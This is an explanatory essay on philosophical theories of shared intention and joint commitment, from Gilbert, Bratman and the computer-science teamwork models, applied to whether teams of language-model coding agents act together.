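# Shared intention, joint commitment and joint action among AI agents

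## What acting together means and how AI agents work in teams

Joint action is what two or more agents do together, as opposed to similar things that each does alone. Singing a duet and painting a house with a friend are joint actions. Since the late 1980s philosophers have argued about what distinguishes the two, mostly using examples with two or three people. AI systems now also work in pairs and teams, dividing a programming job, sending each other messages and combining the results. It is disputed whether such systems act together in the philosophers' sense or merely side by side. The answer matters for blame, among other things, because people who cause a harm together are often responsible for more than their own share of it.

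### Walking together and walking side by side

The standard example comes from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert (1990), in *Walking Together*. Sue Jones is out walking alone when a man in a black cloak begins to walk about a foot away from her. They are not going for a walk together, however long he keeps pace. Gilbert then supposes that Sue recognises the man as Jack Smith, whom she would like to know, and that each privately wants to keep walking beside the other. This is still not enough, because Jack may think that Sue looks worried and wants to be alone, while Sue may think that Jack, a famous recluse, is hoping she will turn back.

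Jack's and Sue's wishes might also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of them, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. Gilbert thinks this is still not enough, and she tests for what is missing by imagining that Jack draws ahead without noticing. If they are on a walk together, Sue is entitled to call him back with some impatience, and both understand this. She may long to call out even if they only have matching wishes, but then she has no such right. She would gain it if Jack asked to join her and she said she would like some company.

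Michael Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, imagines two friends walking down Fifth Avenue together while someone he calls the Stranger walks alongside. All three walk at about the same speed without colliding. Each does what best serves his own ends given what the others do (game theorists call this an equilibrium), and all of this may be common knowledge. But this description fits a friend and the Stranger as well as it fits the two friends, so it cannot explain what the friends have and the Stranger lacks. Bratman agrees with Gilbert that something is missing from the description, but he doubts that it is always an entitlement to complain.

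An observer cannot tell from people's movements alone whether they are acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells a case from John Searle, who imagined people scattered about a park who all run to a central shelter when it starts to rain, and then the same people making the same movements as dancers in a piece set in that park. Only the dancers are acting together. People can also coordinate without acting together. Stephen Butterfill (2025), in *Three strategies for shared intention*, describes two unsociable people who wash their dishes side by side in a cramped kitchen. They have to time their movements closely, and may politely work around each other, yet each is only washing dishes. Mere coordination is behaviour like this, which fits together without a shared intention.

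### Intention, and why philosophers look for a shared one

A future-directed intention is a settled plan to do something later, which guides further planning until the agent carries it out or drops it. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, gives the example of a plan to visit his sister in Boston next month. The plan requires him to work out how to get a plane ticket and rules out other options, such as a ticket to Paris. He can leave details like the way from the airport to her house for later, and he has reason not to reconsider the plan unless he learns something new. Intentions differ in this way from desires and beliefs. A person can want two things that she knows she cannot both have without making a mistake, but it is a mistake to intend both. And someone who believes that he will offend a guest at a party does not start looking for ways to do it, as he would if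 he intended to.

Philosophers also have an older use for intention, which is to distinguish what people do from what merely happens to them. Butterfill explains the interest in shared intention by analogy. If ordinary intention distinguishes action from mere happening, perhaps a joint counterpart distinguishes joint action from actions performed in parallel. "Shared intention" refers to that counterpart, which is whatever makes a joint action intentionally joint on a given account. Butterfill admits that naming it does not explain what it is.

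The view that joint action involves a shared intention is "almost universal", according to *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action*, lecture notes from the university course Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science. A possible counterexample is that many people who each pursue their own projects may ruin a river, though none of them intends the damage and they are too loosely connected to intend it as a group. If this counts as joint action, then joint action does not always need a shared intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves the case open because it is unclear whether the damage was joint in the relevant sense.

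Two people with the same intention do not yet have a shared one. One tourist intends to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow, and so does another. Each may know of the other's plan, and the plans may even be common knowledge, but the two do not thereby intend to go together, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) points out. There are three main accounts of what more it takes:

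- On the planning view, which is Bratman's, a shared intention is a web of ordinary individual intentions: each person intends that they do the thing together, through plans that fit.
- On the joint commitment view, which Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, restates, people act together when they are bound by a commitment that they make together and that none of them can cancel alone.
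- On the we-mode view of Raimo Tuomela, what counts is whether people think and act as members of a group, for the group's reasons (the we-mode), or as private persons (the I-mode), a contrast he sums up in his *Response to Kirk Ludwig's paper Methodological Individualism, the We-mode, and Team reasoning*.

Butterfill suspects that more than one of these accounts may be right, each about different cases, although most of the literature treats them as rivals. His reason is that people can deliberately follow a theory. Two flatmates who have just read Bratman could form exactly the intentions he lists, write them down, and wash the dishes accordingly. Two others could regard themselves as joint owners of a single intention and act on that. Butterfill acknowledges that his argument doesn't show that either pair fully succeeds, but it makes it harder to assume that one test will classify every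 case. The same applies to software that keeps its plans in writing.

### How language-model agents work

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. The tools are computer operations, such as reading a file, editing it or running a test. A surrounding program sends the model a request and a list of the tools. The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call. If it outputs a call, the program carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, and the cycle repeats. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle in Claude Code, the company's programming agent.

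The text therefore grows with every step, but it must fit in the context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, on the rival programming agent Codex, gives the limit as a maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) for a single call to the model, including both input and output. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in answer to one request, which can fill the window and force a context reset. In a context reset, the text is lost or compressed, and the agent continues from notes or from nothing.

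An agent has two sources to draw on. Its model's training is the same for every copy of the model, while the text currently in its context window belongs to that agent alone. A company can run a thousand copies of a model at once, and they will share many habits, but when one of them makes a decision, the rest don't know about it until it reaches them as text. Two copies of a model are far more alike in their habits than twins raised in the same house. But if their context windows differ, they may know less about each other's plans than strangers on a pavement, who can at least see which way the other is heading.

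Teams of agents come in two common forms. In one, an orchestrator agent divides a task and assigns the parts to worker agents. OpenAI's *Subagents* gives the example of a user who asks Codex to review a proposed code change on six points, including security, bugs and maintainability. The main agent starts one worker per point, waits for all six, and writes a single summary. By default, up to six agents can be open at a time, and workers cannot start workers of their own. A worker need not know that the others exist. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported that programming agents widely supported this pattern by March 2026.

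The other form leaves more to the members. Anthropic explains it in *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, where the feature is still marked as experimental. A lead agent starts several teammates, and three to five is the recommended number. Each is a separate instance with its own context window. A teammate loads the standing instructions for the project and receives a starting message from the lead, but none of the lead's earlier conversation. After that the agents have two main ways to stay in touch:

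- Any agent can send a message to any other by name. The message goes into a file that serves as the recipient's mailbox, and it arrives labelled as coming from another agent and not from the user.
- The agents also have a shared list of tasks, each pending, in progress or completed. A teammate that finishes one task can claim the next free one, and a lock on the file prevents two of them from claiming the same task at once.

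They also share the project's files, and if two teammates edit the same file, one overwrites the other's work. Anthropic therefore advises giving each teammate its own set of files. When the lead asks a teammate to shut down, the teammate can decline and explain why.

Agent teams are also used outside demonstrations. Anthropic reports in *Building effective human-agent teams* that its own agents share the daily upkeep of a codebase, from sorting feedback to writing and reviewing code. Each agent has its own task and schedule, and people set the goals and review the output. "Team", "teammate" and "claim" are product vocabulary, and a company can call two programs teammates without showing that they do anything together in the sense that Sue and Jack do.

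### Agents A and B

Suppose two language-model agents work on a booking system. Agent A rewrites the server, which stores the bookings. Agent B rewrites the program that requests bookings from the server and shows them to customers. Anthropic lists changes like this, which span two sides of an application and give each side to a different teammate, among the best uses of an agent team. A and B must use the same date format. If the server sends 04/03/2026 for the fourth of March and B's program expects the month first, customers will see the third of April, and neither program will crash to reveal the mistake.

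If two employees give separate tasks to agents A and B, and neither agent has any information about the other, both agents may still use the same date format, such as 2026-03-04. This might be luck, but it more likely has a common cause, such as a line in the project's standing instructions or habits that A and B share as copies of one model. Their programs work together, but it would be odd to say that the agents worked together.

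Now suppose each agent reads the other's changes. B finds the format in the server's code and adapts its own program. A checks B's code before each edit and avoids changes that would break it. The agents adjust to each other as people do on a crowded pavement, and they can fail in the same way. Just as two people can both step to the same side, two agents that start with different formats may each switch to the other's at the same moment, so their formats still don't match.

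In the last case, the agents exchange messages and agree who does what. A writes that the server will send dates as year, month and day. B replies that its program will read them that way, and offers to convert the old bookings. A accepts, and adds that it will write to B before changing anything about dates. "Agree" and "accept" here describe the content of the messages, because it is disputed whether the agents have intentions or commitments that the messages express.

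The finished software could be identical in every version, just as the movements in Searle's park were. The versions differ in how A and B handle a change. Suppose A's user asks for a time zone in every date. If A and B have separate tasks, A has no information that gives it a reason to consider B. If each reads the other's changes, B may discover the new format the next time it checks, perhaps after customers have seen wrong dates. If they have an agreement, A has written that it will tell B beforehand, and B can point to what A wrote if A doesn't. A defender of the planning view would ask whether A's earlier plan actually guides what A does next. Gilbert would ask whether B is entitled to complain. Tuomela would ask whether A keeps to the arrangement as a member of the team or for some reason of its own.

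### Group agents and consciousness

Whether the team of A and B is itself an agent is a separate question. Butterfill compares a group agent to a barrier that protesters form across an entrance. The barrier remains when one protester leaves and another takes her place, so it is distinct from the protesters who make it up. A group agent would be distinct from its members in the same way, and would have intentions of its own. Sue and Jack intend to walk together without needing a group agent to intend it for them.

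An individual can also belong to a group agent without sharing its aims. Suppose the United States is an agent that funds more physics research to win the space race. A graduate student takes the money and does research on rockets, but cares only about a career and a mortgage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to argue that belonging to a larger agent does not explain acting together, which seems to require each participant to be committed to the common goal. A worker agent may be in the student's position if it converts dates because it was instructed to, and the project's purpose never appears in its context window.

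Philip Pettit's argument for group minds, the best known, concerns group decisions that no member would make alone. Suppose three colleagues must decide whether to take the train from the airport in Chicago, and will take it only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough. Each thinks the train fails a different criterion, so each alone would say no. But on each criterion, two of the three think it passes. If they have agreed to decide by majority vote on each criterion, the group takes the train against every member's judgement. Pettit concludes that some groups have minds of their own. Critics reply that the members' individual intentions to keep the group consistent explain the result just as well. An orchestrator that counted its workers' votes on each criterion could produce the same pattern, but that would not show whether any two workers had acted together.

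Whether an agent is conscious is also a separate question, at least for philosophers who identify an intention by what it does. Bratman allows that much of the content of people's intentions is tacit. They may consciously think only that they are doing something together, while the rest is implicit in their dispositions to adjust and help. Decision theory requires even less, since it ascribes preferences to anything whose behaviour fits a certain pattern. Butterfill notes that researchers apply it to bacteria, businesses and countries. Some philosophers would object that having an intention takes a mind, and perhaps self-awareness as well. Anyone who accepts that has to decide whether A and B have minds before asking what they intend together.

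## The planning view of shared intention, in philosophy and computer science

The planning view tries to explain shared intention in terms of ordinary individual plans. Someone who plans to visit a sister in Boston is under pressure to find a means of getting there and to reject options that clash with the trip. Bratman argues that when two people have plans about what they will do together, and each plan incorporates the other's in the right way, the same pressure leads them to cooperate. His explanation doesn't require a group mind or a special kind of intention. In the 1990s, computer scientists used closely related ideas to specify what a program needs in order to work in a team.

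### Bratman's conditions

Bratman has restated his account several times, with small groups in mind in which nobody has authority over the others. For two friends who intend to go to New York together, the main conditions are:

1. Each friend intends that the two of them go to New York.
2. Each intends that they go by way of the other's intention, and by way of meshing subplans, which are detailed plans that the two can carry out together.
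3. Each friend's intention persists if the other's does, and only if it does, other things being equal.
4. All of this is common knowledge between them.
5. They get to New York through mutual responsiveness, so that each adjusts plans and actions to those of the other with the joint trip in view.

Intending that two people both go somewhere is more than expecting it. Bratman points out that a stranger walking down Fifth Avenue may expect the person beside him to keep walking, and may time his steps accordingly, while looking for a way to delay her. He has no reason to help if she stumbles. But someone who intends that he and a friend both reach New York has a reason to help if she can't manage her luggage, because part of what he intends is in danger. He has to find a means to it, just as he has to find a ticket for himself.

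The account would be circular if "going together" already meant going with a shared intention. Bratman therefore uses the phrase in a neutral sense, in which two strangers on the same plane also go to New York together. The other conditions have to distinguish shared intention from cases like this.

In his best-known example, a man intends that he and another man go to New York, and plans to achieve this by forcing the other into the boot of his car at gunpoint. Even if the other man has the same plan in reverse, they don't share an intention, because neither intends the trip to come about through the other's intention. Trickery is harder to exclude. Suppose a man and a woman both intend to go to New York together, but she wants to drive and he wants to take the train, so he tricks her into taking the train. He relies on her intention to go to New York but overrides her plan for getting there.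 The requirement that their subplans mesh rules this out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates mesh with two people who intend to paint a house together, where one intends to paint it all green and the other all purple. They can share an intention to paint the house before they choose a colour, but each must intend that their plans will fit together, which gives them a reason to bargain when the plans conflict. They may have different reasons for taking part, as members of rival parties do when they pass a law together.

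The dependence between the intentions excludes a person who would still intend that they both travel after the other had changed her mind, and who would presumably have to take her by force. Bratman gives several possible reasons for this dependence. The trip may be no fun alone, each may need the other's help to board the plane, or they may have exchanged promises.

Requiring common knowledge excludes people whose plans fit together but who don't know of one another's plans. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig, in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, imagines four neighbours around a courtyard who are each preparing the national anthem for an audition. Each knows that the other three practise it at six with their windows open, but not that they know the same about her. Each plans to sing along at six, and so intends that they all sing the anthem together. They do, but it isn't a joint performance,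 because no one's plan treats the others as knowing participants.

Mutual responsiveness has to be aimed at something that both parties intend. Bratman notes that two soldiers fighting to the death respond to each other very closely, but not with such an aim.

In 1992 Bratman also required mutual support. *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman 2003) lists it with mutual responsiveness and commitment to the joint activity as the three features of what Bratman then called shared cooperative activity. This requirement excludes two singers who perform a duet but would each let the other falter. Ludwig follows Bratman in holding that such singers can still sing together intentionally, so a lack of mutual support shows only that people are not fully cooperating. In his later account, Bratman derives a weaker disposition to help from the intentions themselves. Someone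 who intends that they both get to New York will normally help the other if help is needed and not too burdensome.

### Too much or too little

Bratman now offers his conditions as sufficient for a shared intention, but not necessary. A team of AI agents that fails one of them might therefore still share an intention in some other way and be acting together.

Ludwig agrees with most of the account but thinks some of its conditions are unnecessary. Saboteurs who agree not to contact each other during a mission can't adjust to each other, yet they act together. When the stakes are high, people may also form the right intentions without much confidence that the others will persist, and Ludwig asks what that confidence would have added if they succeed. He also doubts that subplans must mesh in every detail. Suppose two people agree to paint half a house each but misunderstand where to start,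 so that one begins further round than the other expects. They still paint the house together. But partial meshing is not enough. Two gangsters may each plan to lure the other to a deserted car park and drive him to New York in the boot. Their plans fit together only until they both arrive. Ludwig concludes that the parties need to understand their roles in the same way, within a margin of error that he finds hard to state.

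Bratman's conditions may also be too weak. *Joint Action Lecture 03*, a set of lecture notes on Bratman, describes two bitter rivals handcuffed to the steering wheel of a moving car. One intends to kill them both by forcing the other, at gunpoint, to help drive over a cliff. A jolt throws the gun out of reach, but she then realises that her rival has exactly the same intention, so she no longer needs it. The notes treat this as a possible counterexample, though their author has come to doubt it. In a related example, two people want to roll a ball to different targets on a table that each can tilt along only one axis. Each can use the other's plan to reach his or her own target, and sees it merely as an opportunity or an obstacle. If they can still meet Bratman's conditions, those conditions leave out something about how partners regard each other. Software agents with separate users could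 easily end up in this position, since each may read the other's plans only to exploit or avoid them.

### Intending what is not mine to settle

People normally intend only what they take to be up to them. Someone who wants to have dinner with a friend can't settle the matter alone, because the friend may say no. If she could settle it alone, the decision would hardly be shared. This is a basic objection to the planning view, which seems to require each participant to have an intention that nobody in a shared activity can have. David Velleman pressed this objection, and Annette Baier raised a related one.

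In Velleman's own solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, each person intends the activity on condition that the other intends it too. Critics worry that two conditional intentions don't settle whether the two people will act. If each will go only if the other will, staying at home fits their intentions as well as going does.

Bratman replies that a person can intend something that depends on what he doesn't control if he can reasonably predict how it will turn out. If the forecast is good, he can intend to work on his tan at the beach this afternoon. A partner is in one respect easier to rely on than the weather, because the two intentions sustain each other. Each traveller can be confident that if he continues to intend the trip, the other will too, and that they will then go. Bratman adds that the other still controls her own intentions. It may still seem odd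 to treat a partner as something to forecast. The reply is also more convincing about intentions that people already have than about how they form them, since Bratman requires the intentions to depend on each other only for their persistence.

Another objection, from developmental psychology, is that young children seem to play and work together well before they can manage thoughts about other people's intentions regarding their own intentions. Elisabeth Pacherie, in *Intentional joint agency* (2013), therefore proposes a "lite" kind of shared intention, which relies on identifying with a group and reasoning from its point of view. Bratman answers that the complicated contents can be tacit and may show only in dispositions, such as reacting with "oh darn it!" on letting the other down. He also allows that other psychological mechanisms may serve the same function. This protects his account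 from the objection, but it may then explain little about what children have when they act together. Language-model agents present nearly the opposite problem, because they can easily write out thoughts about each other's intentions, but it is unclear whether these thoughts guide what they do.

### The joint persistent goal

Computer scientists had a practical reason to care about such questions, because they had to decide when members of a team should send each other messages. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) begins with a convoy in which one driver leads another who doesn't know his way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. But if the leader realises that he doesn't know the way either, he has to give up the goal, and nothing in his intention stops him from speeding off and leaving the other driver puzzled. The mere possibility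 that a driver has dropped out without saying so also causes trouble. If the follower pulls over because of engine trouble, the leader may conclude that the follower now knows the way, and drive on.

Levesque and his co-authors start their solution from a single agent. An agent has a persistent goal to achieve p if it believes that p is not yet true, wants p to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that p is true or never will be. It may also drop the goal if it comes to believe that q, its reason for having the goal, is false. Replacing belief with mutual belief (which is like common knowledge, except that the beliefs may be false) does not give a workable definition for a team, because members find things out separately. A member who discovers that p is impossible must drop the goal at once, before the team mutually believes that p is impossible.

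They therefore define a weak goal. An agent has a weak goal to achieve p with a partner in any one of these cases:

- It does not believe that p is true yet, and wants p to become true.
- It believes that p is true, and wants the two of them to believe this mutually.
- It believes that p will never be true, and wants the two of them to believe this mutually.

With x and y for the two agents, the definition of a joint persistent goal is then, in slightly simplified notation:

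JPG(x, y, p, q) = MB(¬p) ∧ MG(p) ∧ UNTIL [MB(p) ∨ MB(□¬p) ∨ MB(¬q)] WMG(p)

MB stands for mutual belief, MG(p) for mutual belief that both agents want p, and WMG(p) for mutual belief that both have the weak goal. □¬p means that p will never be true. In words, x and y mutually believe that p is not yet true and that they both want it. They also keep mutually believing that each has at least the weak goal, until they mutually believe that p is true, that p will never be true, or that the reason q no longer holds.

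An agent that privately learns that the goal is impossible or has been reached can stop pursuing it, but then has the goal of telling its partner. The 1990 definition deals less well with a goal that has become pointless, because an agent that privately learns that q, the reason for the goal, is false has no separate goal of reporting it. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) covers this case as well. The computer scientist Peter Stone gives the fuller version in lecture slides, in which a team member either wants p, or believes that p is true, impossible or irrelevant and has the goal of letting the team know.

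A member that has lost track of the others can carry on because this duty to tell means they will say if it is wasting its time. A team whose members quit at the first doubt would soon disband. But Levesque and colleagues assume for simplicity that the agents can always reach mutual belief eventually, and that an agent never changes its mind about what is impossible. There is also no joint persistent goal if one party to a treaty doubts that the other wants what the treaty is for, even if both in fact want it. Joint behaviour may not require mutual belief, as Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) argue with a counterexample in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*.

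The 1990 paper calls all this a "joint commitment", but this differs from Gilbert's joint commitment because the duty to tell is only a further goal of the agent. The definition doesn't make it an obligation to the agent's partner.

### SharedPlans and STEAM

The joint persistent goal deals with when a team may stop, and has much less to say about how the team works out what to do. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action*, take up that problem with a model called SharedPlans. Their main example is a dinner. Kate will make the appetiser, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. For this to be a collaborative plan, they need:

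- mutual belief about the recipe, meaning the set of steps that make up the dinner, though the recipe may still be incomplete
- an intention on the part of each that they make the dinner
- an intention on the part of each that the other succeed with his or her steps
- individual plans for the steps that one of them does alone, and a further collaborative plan for the dessert.

Grosz and Kraus distinguish intending to do something, which is possible only for one's own actions, from intending that something be the case. For example, Kate intends to make the appetiser and intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna. She therefore can't adopt a plan that uses the only lasagna pan, and she considers ways to help him, such as picking up his child so that he has time to cook. If she intended only that there be a dinner, she could take the pan and expect Dan to make spaghetti. Grosz and Kraus argue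 that agents built this way have all three features that Bratman listed in 1992.

No participant needs to know the whole plan. Dan must believe that Kate has a workable recipe for the appetiser, but he needn't know what it is. This reduces the number of messages they exchange, but conflicts can go unnoticed. If Kate plans to use all the mushrooms and doesn't know that the lasagna needs some, she won't see the conflict. Two language-model agents with separate context windows run the same risk whenever a plan depends on a detail that only one of them has read.

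The models also differ on whether a member who gives up her part must tell the others. With a joint persistent goal, she must tell them before her commitment ends. In SharedPlans, Kate will consider telling Dan that she can't make the appetiser if she still intends that they have dinner and thinks that telling him would help. If she has given up on the dinner, she will tell him only if she has some other reason, such as wanting him to cook with her again. Grosz and Kraus regard this as flexibility and leave designers to decide how considerate an agent should be, but it is a weakness for a partner who depends on being told.

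Both models needed more work before they could run as software. Grosz and Kraus present their model as a specification for designers, and they describe how Nick Jennings turned a modified version of the joint persistent goal into rules for software that managed electricity transport. Jennings's experiments suggested that agents waste less work when one that can't do its part tells the group.

Milind Tambe's STEAM, from 1997, was a teamwork program that designers could reuse in different settings. Tambe had worked on simulated helicopter pilots whose coordination depended on rules written for particular situations, and these rules failed when something unforeseen happened. If a scout crashed, for example, the rest of the company might wait indefinitely for its report. STEAM gave the pilots explicit team goals modelled on the joint persistent goal, and arranged them in a hierarchy of partly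 worked-out plans, as in SharedPlans. An agent weighed the drawbacks of sending a message against the likely damage if its teammates lacked the information, and could stay silent if they had probably noticed already. If the team lost a member, the others checked whether the task was still possible without it and whether another agent could take over its role. Tambe also used STEAM for simulated football players.

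Some of this survives in current systems, though often as a record or a convention and not as part of how the agents reason. An agent in a Claude Code team can report success by marking a task as completed in the task list, but the list has no status for a task that turns out to be impossible or pointless. An agent that discovers this has to send a message, and whether it does depends on its instructions and training, because there is no built-in rule like the one in the joint persistent goal.

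Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff (2026), in *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems*, revive the idea of checking intentions before anyone acts. Their demonstration covers one scenario in a simulated plant. A scheduling agent plans a production run that will draw about 92 per cent of the plant's peak load from two to four in the afternoon, while an energy agent intends to keep the load below 80 per cent from one to five. A language model translates both statements into a standard form, and ordinary code then finds the conflict and suggests running the batch after five. Neither agent has to intend that their plans mesh, because a separate program checks whether they do. Levesque and his co-authors would probably compare the agents to drivers who obey the same traffic lights, not to drivers in a convoy.

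### Agents A and B under Bratman's conditions

In the version where they exchange messages, agents A and B are more like a convoy. They have agreed on a date format, B has offered to convert the old bookings, and A has promised to write to B before changing anything about dates. Their joint activity is showing customers the right dates.

Bratman's account requires A to intend this whole result, not only that the server send a certain format. We can't tell from the messages whether A does. Suppose B's program crashes on old bookings that have no date. If A treats this as a problem for its own work and looks for a solution, it behaves as someone who intended the joint result would. If A only confirms that the server sends what was promised, it is closer to the Stranger.

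The result must also come about through B's plans. A and B share the project's files, so A could open B's program and rewrite the part that reads dates. This would be like the example of the boot of the car, because customers would see the right dates without B's intention playing any part. A's promise to write first suggests that A intends to work through B's plans instead. Their subplans mesh on the format, but A might also be planning to replace the table that holds the old bookings while B converts them. They can still have a shared intention if each would revise its plan on learning of the clash.

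The weakest point is the dependence between the intentions. If A's instructions require the format whatever B does, A will keep using it even after B's user cancels B's task. Ludwig would not see this as a serious failing, since he doubts that a shared intention needs such dependence. On common knowledge, the exchange is at least open, since both context windows contain the same messages. Mutual responsiveness can only become evident later, for instance when A's user asks for a time zone, A tells B, and B changes its program to match.

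For Bratman, the words alone would not be enough for a shared intention. In *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) discusses a case of Gilbert's in which two people agree to walk to the bank although each secretly intends not to. He accepts that they may owe each other something, but since neither intends the walk, they have no shared intention that could explain it. A and B could be in a similar position without being insincere if their messages had no effect on their later steps.

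A joint persistent goal would also require B to tell A, and not just stop work, if B learned that there was no point in converting the old bookings because the company was about to delete them.

### Defined by function

None of these tests depends on what A and B are made of, which is the best reason to think that artificial agents could pass them. For Bratman, a plan is an intention because of how it guides further planning. A shared intention likewise coordinates people's actions and planning, and gives them a framework for bargaining. Bratman leaves open that different arrangements could play these roles. If A's arrangement with B leads it to look for ways to keep the dates right, to reject changes that would break B's program and to keep to the arrangement unless it learns something new, then A has a state that plays the role of an intention. It would be arbitrary to refuse to call that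 state an intention only because part of it is in a text file. Levesque and colleagues had machines in mind from the start, and in a footnote they tell readers to take "he" as "it" where the agent is a robot.

One possible reply is that intentions are subject to norms. On Bratman's view, a planning agent normally accepts that its plans ought to be consistent, and this acceptance helps to guide it. A defender of artificial agents can say that accepting a norm is also a matter of function, and that an agent shows this acceptance when it notices and corrects a conflict between its plans without being told to. The more serious limit is that, on Bratman's view, an agent can have goals without being a planning agent. A program that chose each step afresh could pursue a goal effectively and still have no plans to share. Whether language-model agents are like that depends on how they behave over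 time and can't be settled by definition.

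## The joint commitment view and whether AI agents can owe each other anything

Bratman looks for shared intention in what each person plans, while Gilbert looks for it in what people openly do to bind themselves. On her view, two people who agree to take a walk have a joint commitment from that moment, even if each privately hopes the walk will fall through. Applying this view to AI agents requires that they be able to bind themselves, and many philosophers doubt that a machine can. The view's apparent advantage for software is that the messages between agents are on record, while it is hard to tell whether an agent has plans of its own.

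### How a joint commitment comes about

Gilbert explains her account with Marta and José, who are walking to the bank together. In the basic case, a joint commitment forms like this:

1. Each openly expresses personal readiness for the two of them to be committed to a goal. Marta might ask "Shall we walk to the bank?" and José might answer "Yes, let's."
2. These expressions are common knowledge between them.
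3. The commitment now exists. Marta and José, taken together, ought to pursue the goal, and their personal inclinations are not enough to outweigh this.
4. Each also has an individual commitment to act in a way that, combined with what the other does, fulfils the joint one.
5. Unless they have some special understanding, neither can cancel the joint commitment alone. Both have to take part in ending it.

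They commit themselves to the goal "as a body", which means their actions should add up to those of a single person with that goal. If they are giving a room one coat of paint and José has just painted a wall, Marta shouldn't paint it again. Gilbert notes that this is close to Bratman's meshing subplans. People can also express readiness to let one of them decide, and that person's decisions then commit them all. For Gilbert, people act together when they are jointly committed to a goal and each acts in light of that commitment to promote the goal.

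Gilbert thinks joint commitment explains several facts that any account of acting together has to explain. If José suddenly stops halfway through their walk, Marta can demand that he keep walking and rebuke him if he doesn't, while a passer-by can't. José therefore has a directed obligation, a duty owed to a particular party, who may demand that he meet it and complain if he doesn't. Gilbert thinks Marta has this authority because she helped make the commitment. She is one of the two people who determined what José ought to do, so she demands something that is in a sense hers. The obligation does not depend on morality, so two thieves can owe each other their parts in a burglary even though neither should do his part or demand the other's.

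Leaving also requires the other's agreement. If José announces that he is going home, Marta may feel that he should have asked her first. But if Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk along talking for as long as it suits them both, either may stop at any time, because they both understand the walk that way. Someone who is unable to go on can also just say so.

Two people can still share a goal after both have privately stopped wanting to reach it. Marta and José may each hope to end the walk early, she by starting a quarrel halfway and he by complaining about his knee. Getting to the bank is still their goal, and it can still motivate them, because each knows that the other is entitled to object if they stop.

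Smith (2015) says in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity* that this last point is the main difference from Bratman. Any participant can end a shared intention of Bratman's kind by dropping her own part, but a joint commitment ends only when the parties fulfil it or agree to end it. Smith compares being jointly committed to having made a promise. A joint commitment consists of something people did in the past and the fact that they have neither fulfilled nor cancelled it since, and it affects what they do only through their beliefs and memories. So A's joint commitment with B doesn't have to be a state inside A. A could have it and take no account of it, as people do with promises they have forgotten.

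### Assurance and the survey experiments

Bratman accepts that people who act together often have obligations to each other, but he thinks these are familiar moral ones. Bratman (2008) traces them to assurance, reliance and promises. If José has assured Marta that he will come, or has encouraged her to count on him, he owes her something, just as he would if he had assured her that he would feed her cat. Such obligations accompany most shared activities, but they are not part of what makes the activities shared. For example, two people who meet by accident, walk together briefly and then part may have no obligation to keep walking together.

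*Joint Action*, a set of lecture notes on commitment, partly sides with Bratman. It finds no good reason so far to think that every shared intention involves such obligations, and it quotes the philosopher Abe Roth's remark that someone may be noncommittal about a walk if the other person might turn out to be unpleasant company. Gilbert could reply that such a walk is like Patty's and Fred's. The notes also suggest that commitments between the participants might supply what Bratman's conditions leave out in cases like the tilting table, where two people merely exploit each other's plans.

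Bratman and Gilbert disagree most directly about an example in which Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill. On the way up, Ned decides to go only halfway and doesn't tell Olive, who then tells a friend that their intention is to hike to the top. Gilbert thinks Olive is right, but Bratman thinks the shared intention ended when Ned changed his mind.

In *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, Michael and Butterfill (2022) tested whether other people share Gilbert's intuition. They divided 92 people into three groups. The first read about a hike without complications, the second read a version in which Ned and Olive had each secretly decided to turn back early, and the third read about two people hiking separately. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 5, whether Olive's statement was accurate and whether the two had a commitment and an obligation to reach the top.

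On Gilbert's view, the secret decisions should make no difference, but they lowered average agreement with Olive's statement from 4.56 to 2.43, and agreement that there was a commitment from 4.08 to 2.43. Michael and Butterfill repeated the experiment with 91 people and a more natural sentence, "We will walk to the top of the hill". Agreement with it fell from 4.50 to 2.44, not significantly different from the rating for separate hikers. In a third experiment, two players secretly decide to stop a five-set tennis match after the second set. Participants accepted the statement that the players were playing five sets about as often as when neither player had changed their mind, which fits Gilbert's view, but they were again less inclined to see a commitment. The ratings for obligation hardly changed in any of the experiments.

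These results are a problem for Gilbert because she holds that people who act together understand that they have these obligations, and that this understanding is part of what a shared intention is. But in the experiment both hikers had changed their minds, whereas in Gilbert's example only Ned had. As Michael and Butterfill acknowledge, she could be wrong about cases where both people change their minds and still be right that one party can't withdraw alone. People may also find "obligation" too strong a word for a hike.

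Michael and Butterfill also describe an earlier study by Javier Gomez-Lavin and Matthew Rachar, in which people seemed to think that someone who leaves a joint activity must tell the others but needn't ask their permission. The philosopher Guido Löhr objected that the questions were worded differently, asking whether the person "should" tell the others but whether he "has to" ask their permission. If the finding is right, ordinary expectations are closer to the duty to tell in Levesque and colleagues' joint persistent goal than to Gilbert's joint commitment.

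### What an agent would need in order to owe something

Even if Gilbert is right about people, A and B can't form a joint commitment just by exchanging the right messages. Each party must express its own readiness, so something about A must count as being ready. A shop sign that reads "We promise to beat any price" doesn't express any readiness of its own. A's case is less clear, because A wrote its message to B in response to their situation, and the message may influence what A does next. A's user can overrule A at any time, but employees are in a similar position and can still make promises to colleagues about matters their employer leaves to them.

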